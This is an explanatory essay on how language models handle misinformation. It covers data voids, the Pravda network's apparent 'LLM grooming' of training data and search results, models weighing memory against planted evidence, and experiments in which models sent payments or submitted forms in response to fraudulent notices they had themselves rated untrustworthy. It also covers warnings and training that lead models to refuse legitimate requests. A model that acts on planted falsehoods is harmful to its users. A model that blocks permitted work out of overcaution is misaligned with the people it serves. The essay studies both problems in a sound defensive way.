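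Researchers at Microsoft call such gaps data voids. Lawfare contrasts them with heavily reported events such as the massacre in Bucha, where every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia and rejected the Kremlin's denials. Chatbots seem least reliable when readers can find few good sources themselves and so most need help.

When a model finds no reliable report of an event, how much this counts against the claim depends on how likely reliable outlets would be to cover such an event. Suppose the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. If reliable outlets would report such an event 95% of the time, finding no report lowers the probability that the claim is true to 0.05/(0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%. If they would report it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.8/(0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against a second fire at a famous cathedral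 but weak evidence against a remark at a village meeting. The model also has to consider how long ago the event supposedly happened, since even a cathedral fire goes unreported for the first few minutes.

*LLMPEDIA* (2026) shows how often a check can fail to find evidence for a true statement. Researchers had language models write encyclopaedia articles from memory, then checked 20,092 statements from them. As the subjects became more remote from the starting topic, the share of statements they could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they found to be false stayed below 2%. The drop came almost entirely from statements they could neither confirm nor refute. A propagandist's invented quotations will be false far more often than these encyclopaedia statements, but a checker that labelled everything unconfirmed as false would have made many mistakes on the obscure subjects.

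A model that encounters a data void should describe it to the reader. One of the NPR questions was how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This reply explains why the numbers are doubtful, and ChatGPT didn't need to know the true number to give it.

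Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that chatbots were generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately, and that paid versions gave more confidently incorrect answers than free ones. The test covered news citation rather than misinformation, but in both cases a chatbot must notice that its search has failed in order to abstain.

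### Flooding the web

Propagandists can also fill a data void on purpose. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed it in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. By NewsGuard's count, they published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading only 207 false claims.

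Few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites received fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, therefore suspects that the network publishes them for machines to read. Its researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming" and make their case in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

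Flooding could affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers might collect the articles as training data, and the model would learn the claims, or a chatbot's search might find the articles when a user asks a question. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the network's sites from its training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains, but this would not stop a search from returning the same sites later.

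Copies of a report should not make a checker more confident in it. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if an event happened as if it did not. Ten independent reports multiply the odds that the event happened by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten copies of one report multiply them by only 2, because nine of the copies add no evidence. The network's sites translate and rearrange what they copy, so a checker has to recognise when differently worded reports have the same origin.

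How well flooding works in practice is disputed. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories in early 2025 and reported that they repeated them in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a rate of 5%. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

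The Harvard study tested four chatbots with 13 prompts on one day in April 2025, repeating each prompt from several accounts in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited the Pravda network. Only four did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim. All 34 answers citing the network were to the ten prompts about narrow, obscure claims, rather than the three about widely debunked ones. If the network had influenced the models broadly, we would expect them to cite its sites on well-covered subjects too.

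The study concludes that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. It gives fairly good evidence that the network has not corrupted chatbots in general, though it used only 13 prompts and the models are now old. Its evidence against the idea that flooding works through search is much weaker, because a flooder who wants chatbots to repeat a claim would choose subjects that nobody else covers, and the study accepts that somebody may create a void artificially. A low citation rate also doesn't show what a model learned in training, since the model could repeat a falsehood without citing anything.

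Even answers that did not support a claim could lend the Pravda network some credibility. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without using them as support, about a third presented them as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation.

In the NPR test, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, which suggests that chatbots are not especially vulnerable to propaganda sites. But Anthropic's Claude cited such sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, or it may have cited them because the search found little else.

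### When the evidence contradicts what a model believes

A model could resist planted evidence by relying on what it learned in training, but it would also resist accurate reports that contradicted that training. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven models handle this conflict.

The researchers first asked each model to judge claims several times without evidence, and called it confident if it gave the same verdict every time. When the model had been right, they gave it misleading evidence, which GPT-4o produced by swapping names in real evidence or changing its meaning. When it had been wrong, they gave it the real evidence. A second experiment used 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. It included only claims that the models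 had rejected when they had no evidence. The table gives the results for five of the models when they were confident.

| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite misleading evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given accurate evidence | Accepted accurate evidence about a new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
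| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

A program that always accepted the evidence would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, and one that always ignored it would score the reverse. Both total 100, so a model has to score more than that to show any ability to judge when to trust evidence. DeepSeek-V3 totals 112, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B total only 65 and 61. The low totals may be partly because the claims a model first gets wrong are harder to judge, even with the right documents.

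A model that judged claims accurately without evidence did not necessarily use evidence well. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V3. Both fell to 45% of all claims when misleading evidence accompanied the ones each had got right.

Every claim in the experiment on new events was true and came with supporting evidence, so a model that accepted every claim would have got a perfect score. Llama3-8B probably did so well because it accepts claims too easily, since it was also the model that misleading evidence swayed most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, rejected most of the accurate reports. A model like that might tell a user who asked about the monastery fire that there had been no fire.

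Sun and colleagues propose to choose between memory and evidence by checking which gives the more stable answer. The program asks the model for the probability p that a claim is true, five times with the evidence and five times without. It computes the entropy H(p) of each answer in bits, with "true" and "false" as the only options, and then

instability = H(average of the five p) − average of the five H(p).

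This measure is zero when all five answers agree and grows as they diverge. The program uses the answer from memory if it is more stable than the answer based on evidence by a set margin, between 0.06 and 0.08. Otherwise, it follows the evidence. On a test that gave equal weight to correct and incorrect evidence, six models using this method were right between 57% and 63% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

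The method is least suited to new events, because a model can give the same wrong verdict every time. GPT-4o-mini did so on 86% of the new claims. For an event after the model's cutoff, it would be safer to give its memory much less weight, however consistent it is, provided the model has access to its cutoff date and the date of the event. All seven models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026. Within the Llama3 family, the largest version balanced memory and evidence much better than the smaller ones, so stronger models may handle these conflicts better.

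Sun and colleagues left out cases in which the retrieved documents contradict each other. Early reports of breaking news often do, as they did on the day of the monastery strike. A model could not have decided between the two governments' accounts from memory, and the checker would have had to compare the sources or wait for better ones.

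## Better discrimination or more doubt

A program that calls every claim false would reject every new falsehood, although it has learnt nothing about misinformation. Its 100% rejection rate would exceed the 76% that Raza and colleagues report for their fine-tuned models on held-out claims. A higher rejection rate on unseen claims is therefore evidence of generalisation only if the system still accepts true claims about as often as before.

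### What extra rejections cost

Out of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, the imaginary system that rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones gets 40 rejections right and 95 wrong. In general,

correct rejections / wrong rejections = (false claims / true claims) × (rejection rate / false-alarm rate).

In the example this comes to (50/950) × (0.8/0.1) ≈ 0.42. For half of the rejections to be correct, the system would have to reject false claims at 19 times the rate at which it rejects true ones. If it still rejected 80% of false claims, it could reject only about 4% of true ones. The problem is easy to miss in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, where 89% of the same system's rejections would be correct. The proportion of false claims in practice depends on how the system is used. Most claims are true if it scans every post on a platform, but more are false if people consult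 it only when they are suspicious.

By the same arithmetic, a small rise in the false-alarm rate would cancel the gain from training on labelled falsehoods. After training, Raza and colleagues' models rejected 76.0% of false claims, up from 45.8%. If 5% of claims are false, that is about 15 more correct rejections per 1,000 claims. Each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate would add 9.5 wrong rejections, so a rise of 1.6 points would produce as many new errors as the training removed. Raza and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

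### Teaching people techniques instead of verdicts

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they applied inoculation theory to online misinformation. McGuire's method protected one belief at a time, which does not help with a claim nobody has anticipated. Later researchers therefore taught the techniques that many false claims share, such as blaming a scapegoat or inventing a conspiracy.

This approach assumes that techniques recur more reliably than claims do, and Kanaan and colleagues found some support for that. They compared 4,298 English-language claims that fact-checkers had examined in 2023 with 5,090 from 2024. Depending on the topic, only 1% to 5% of the later claims shared even a modest amount of vocabulary with an earlier one. But seven of the ten kinds of claim they had defined in advance stayed about equally common. For example, claims that a picture or video shows some event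 made up 12.3% in 2023 and 14.9% in 2024. The comparison counted shared words, so it would have missed an earlier claim repeated in different words. The ten kinds also covered only about a quarter of the claims, and accurate reports use pictures and quotations too.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, tested five short videos about emotional manipulation, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised studies with 6,464 participants, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. The researchers then showed videos to YouTube users and put a single test question to 22,632 people, including some who had not seen a video. Viewers answered about 18 hours later on average and were 5% better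 at recognising the techniques, according to the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*.

The largest campaign of this kind reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the campaign's three videos on 19,735 people. Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped make the videos, funded the study. The videos dealt with scapegoating, taking things out of context, and discrediting opponents. They improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones, but the effects were small, about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer would outscore a randomly chosen non-viewer 52% to 61% of the time.

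The study also tested whether a video about one technique helped people with the other two. This is the closest human counterpart to asking whether a model can reject an unfamiliar kind of falsehood, and the results are mostly negative. In the supplement to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, only two of 12 such comparisons show an improvement in the ability to identify techniques. After the longer scapegoating video, for example, people were 0.21 standard deviations better at spotting posts that took things out of context, but 0.23 worse at recognising that comparable posts did not, so the two changes cancelled out. Transfer was slightly better for ratings of how manipulative a post was, which improved in four of 12 comparisons. The count of two is somewhat uncertain, because an exploratory analysis that allowed for differences between individual posts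 found that the scapegoating videos did help people identify discrediting.

What people learn also fades. CORDIS's *There's a new way to combat false claims and fake news* describes five experiments, led by Rakoen Maertens of Oxford, with more than 11,000 participants. Texts, videos and a game worked about equally well, but their effects wore off unless people received a reminder.

### Do inoculated people see better or doubt more?

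Those experiments used the game Bad News, in which players spend about 15 minutes in the role of a fake news producer and try to gain followers with six manipulative techniques. Several studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) objected in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that these studies had not separated discrimination from response bias.

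Suppose a player accepts 80% of true headlines and 40% of fake ones before the game, and 60% of true headlines and 20% of fake ones afterwards. She now rejects 80% of the fakes instead of 60%, but her accuracy on a test with equal numbers of true and fake headlines stays at 70%.

To look for such shifts, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five papers on Bad News and a shorter game about COVID-19 called Go Viral!. Participants had rated headlines on seven-point scales. The researchers treated each point on the scale as a possible boundary between accepting and rejecting, and calculated the AUC from the results. They measured response bias with the formula

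B″ = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF],

where H is the share of true items that a person accepts and F the share of fake ones. The value is −1 for someone who accepts everything and 1 for someone who rejects everything. For the imaginary player it rises from −0.45 to 0.45. These are some of the results for people who played a game:

| Game and number of players | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
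|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News, 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Bias rose in every row, while discrimination changed little. With so many players, the improvement in discrimination in the first row is too large to be luck, but that test had only five items, three fakes that the researchers wrote and two pieces of real news. In the Go Viral! study, discrimination also improved from 0.84 to 0.86 in a control group that did not play, so the game may have added very little.

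In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the experiments with 353 psychology students. The original used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, so the four student teams running the replication raised the number of true tweets to eight. Playing Bad News lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. Players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones, measured by AUC, did not improve, though one of the four teams found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones.

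In the main reply, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. These researchers develop such interventions themselves, and one of them, Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote the proposal to immunise language models.

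In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford considers this reply strong but not decisive, because all the data come from the proponents' own research group. If the group's experiments share a flaw, such as fakes with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more experiments does not remove it. Stafford also cites independent 2024 work by Hoes and colleagues, which found that prominent interventions reduced misperceptions but increased scepticism.

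The quality of the test items probably explains part of the disagreement. If every fake headline uses a technique from the game and no true headline does, players can learn to separate them almost perfectly. The more closely the true headlines resemble the fakes, the more this skill turns into general suspicion. Detectors that rely on style have the same weakness, as would a language model trained to recognise the six patterns on Raza and colleagues' list.

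### Machine-written misinformation that was mostly true

Some language models react to warnings much as the students reacted to the game. Kanaan and colleagues asked three models to rate the credibility of 250 genuine texts and 250 pieces of misinformation written by other models. In some runs, the models first read a warning, examples of misinformation, or an unrelated message. The unrelated message made Llama-3.1-8B about as suspicious of all the texts as machine-written examples of misinformation did, and its AUC stayed at 0.67 in both cases. A short warning raised Gemma-2-27B's AUC from 0.76 to 0.82, but machine-written examples lowered it to 0.68.

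These figures do not measure how well the models detect falsehoods, because the researchers found that their "misinformation" was hardly ever false. They had asked four models, including GPT-4o, for misleading stories about elections, public services, health, finance and education. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, then selected the 8,201 of 10,794 stories that it judged an average reader would find credible and want to share. Two people checked 150 of these and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. Given the sample size, the real share of verifiably false stories is probably below 2.5%. The two checkers often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, but they always agreed on which stories were problematic.

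The selection method helps explain this result. A text warning of fake bank websites with slightly misspelt addresses sounds credible because such websites exist. Nearly half of the selected texts warned about some deception without addressing the reader.

Developers who want to add machine-written falsehoods to a training corpus, as Raza and colleagues suggest, therefore have to check each one. If these texts had all been labelled false without checking, about three quarters of the labels would have been wrong, and a model trained on them would have learnt to reject accurate statements. It might also have learnt to judge texts by their style. In a separate comparison, two models used vague phrases such as "many residents" and "some experts" about once or twice per paragraph when asked for misinformation, and never when asked for neutral text. These phrases closely resemble the "hedged assertion"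 on Raza and colleagues' list. A detector could score well on such data by recognising which texts had been requested as misinformation, without learning to tell whether they were true.

The audit covers only one procedure, with models from 2024, and a more careful prompt might produce claims that are actually false. A safer method would be to change an established fact, for instance by raising the number of deaths in Przewodów from two to twelve. The developer then knows that the new sentence is false and has the true version to train on.

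### Acting on notices a model distrusts

To test behaviour, Kanaan and colleagues needed texts that were certainly false and asked the reader to do something. They produced 196 false notices, nearly all from fictional organisations, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, much like ordinary scams, and the other 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed deadline or location. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the notices and agreed that 48 asserted something false.

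Five models each read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools that could submit a form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the model issued a complete command containing the details that would cause the loss. They ran each combination of notice and condition once. The table shows how often the models acted.

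| Model | False notices, no rating step | False notices, rating first | False notices rated 3 or lower | Genuine notices, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

The third column of figures is the most important because it shows that these models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. A test that recorded only the ratings would have counted these cases as successes.

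Just asking for a rating of the message made four of the models more careful. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for notices about passwords and payments. Ordinary users do not ask an assistant to rate a message before acting on it, so tests that include this step probably make models look safer than they are.

Part of the gap comes from the user's request. When users only forwarded the details and asked the assistant to handle them as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. But legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had mainly become less willing to act. Lowering a notice's credibility made much less difference. Adding spelling mistakes, capital letters and other signs of a scam reduced the average rating by almost a full point but harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

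The type of risk mattered more. Gemini-3.6-Flash never acted on a false request for passwords or payments, but it acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, even though it rated them only 1.7 on average. Whether a fictional university has moved an exam is an arbitrary fact that training cannot supply. With no other evidence, the assistant may reasonably follow its user's instructions, but it could have asked the user to check first.

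The models acted about as often on real attacks (104 fact-checked claims and 100 scam text messages) as on the invented notices. But in the wider fact-checking archive, only 2.1% of the claims rated false included a direct request to do something. The study is therefore more informative about fraud than about the rumours that make up most misinformation.

A model's correct answer may also fail to influence decisions that depend less obviously on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. The models gave the planted answer to direct questions in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but in a game whose decisions depended on the same facts, they made the corresponding choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. After further training on the truth, the models answered the direct questions correctly again, but their decisions did not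 recover. Tests of whether a system resists misinformation should therefore measure its decisions as well as its rebuttals.

### What a warning prevents and what it blocks

Kanaan and colleagues next put a 44-word warning before the task. In it, they told the model that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fee payments, and that it should verify such claims through an official channel before acting.

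| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The researchers also tried an unrelated message, to check whether any added text would have the same effect. Compared with that message, the warning clearly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. With the warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 7% of the false notices instead of 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of the legitimate requests. If false and genuine notices were equally common, its share of correct responses would fall from 80% to about 70%. Gemma-2-27B's would rise from about 64% to 70%, and the other three would gain two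 points at most.

When false notices are rarer, the warning blocks more legitimate tasks for each harmful action it prevents. If 50 of every 1,000 notices were false, the warning would stop Gemini-3.6-Flash from acting on 11 of them and from completing about 390 legitimate tasks. Every harmful action that the warning prevented concerned logistics, because this model had already refused all the false password and payment requests without a warning. Losing that many legitimate tasks could be worthwhile if the prevented actions would have emptied somebody's bank account instead.

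The warning made all five models better at rating genuine notices above false ones, even Qwen3-14B, whose actions barely changed. Reminding a model of its own earlier rating reduced harmful actions by 16 percentage points on average, about as much as the warning did.

The researchers also tested two longer messages modelled on inoculation, which combined a warning with machine-written examples and refutations. Neither worked better than the short warning on any model, even when the examples had the same format as the attacks. But in an earlier study with only 20 notices, a warning with one worked example cut Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions to 23%, compared with 44% for the warning alone. The example gave no advantage on Gemma-2-9B, and the plain warning did better on Llama-3.1-8B. Examples may therefore help some models, but the evidence does not support the medical analogy, in which exposure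 to a weakened falsehood provides the protection.

### Training on false and genuine notices together

Fine-tuning produced larger improvements than any message. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The correct reply was always the same refusal for false notices and the requested action for genuine ones. They computed the training loss only on the model's reply. They tested the models on 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests, none of which appeared in training. The figures for trained models are averages of three training runs.

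| Model and test | Real attacks, untrained | Real attacks, trained | Genuine requests, untrained | Genuine requests, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

These results are good evidence that the models became better at discrimination, because they acted on far fewer attacks while still completing most genuine requests. Even without the rating step, Gemma-2-9B's share of correct responses on a balanced test would rise from 52% to 78%. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement without that step varied so much between training runs that it may not be reliable.

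Models trained only on the genuine examples became more likely to act than untrained ones, and Llama-3.1-8B acted on 97.2% of the real attacks even with the rating step. The false notices must therefore have taught the models when to refuse. Adding an inoculation message to the trained models cut harmful actions further, to 12.9% and 7.4%, but they completed only 76.0% and 71.6% of genuine requests. The researchers advise against the combination.

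It is less clear what the models learnt to recognise. In one training pair, the false notice says students will lose their financial aid unless they apply by five o'clock that day, while the genuine notice says registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could tell these apart by their urgency. The researchers wrote the genuine notices for the test in a similar way, so a model that rejected every notice with an urgent deadline might do well on the test but wrongly reject one about a student's real deadline. The test also used the same four tools as the training, and the researchers did not check whether the models had lost other abilities.

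Developers who use Raza and colleagues' method could still borrow from this experiment by pairing each false claim with a similar true one, such as the Odesa claim with the prosecutors' finding on Przewodów. They could then measure how often the trained model rejects true claims.

### Refusing legitimate questions

A model can also be too cautious with people who only want information. If someone asks whether a Ukrainian missile killed two people in Poland, the model should answer that prosecutors concluded it did, even though the question resembles Russian propaganda. Researchers call refusing harmless requests like this over-refusal.

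*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) roughly measured how often four models refused to answer, by searching their answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". It used 14,000 answers per model from each of several sets of questions. The search found between 94 and 184 apparent refusals per model on the misconception questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021), and between 3 and 45 on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary quiz questions. The models refused more often when a question touched on a misconception, but still only about 1% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the search would also count "I cannot find any evidence for that", which is a good answer to some of these questions.

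Some models appeared to refuse more often when the questions were medical. On MedQA, a set of exam questions for doctors, the two Llama models gave apparent refusals in about 5% of their answers, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) found that two older models, Llama 2 and Gemma, refused some harmless questions about elections, while Llama 3 and Gemini did not. Safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model overly cautious about a sensitive subject.

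Further training can change these rates unexpectedly. In the first study, training models to sound warmer reduced apparent refusals on TruthfulQA from 184 to 66 for the larger Llama model but raised them from 94 to 261 for Mistral-small. Training a model to answer "This is false" could plausibly cause a similar rise. There seem to be no published over-refusal rates for models trained on labelled falsehoods. Measuring them would require true claims and sincere questions that closely resemble the falsehoods in the training data, because easy quiz questions would not reveal the problem.
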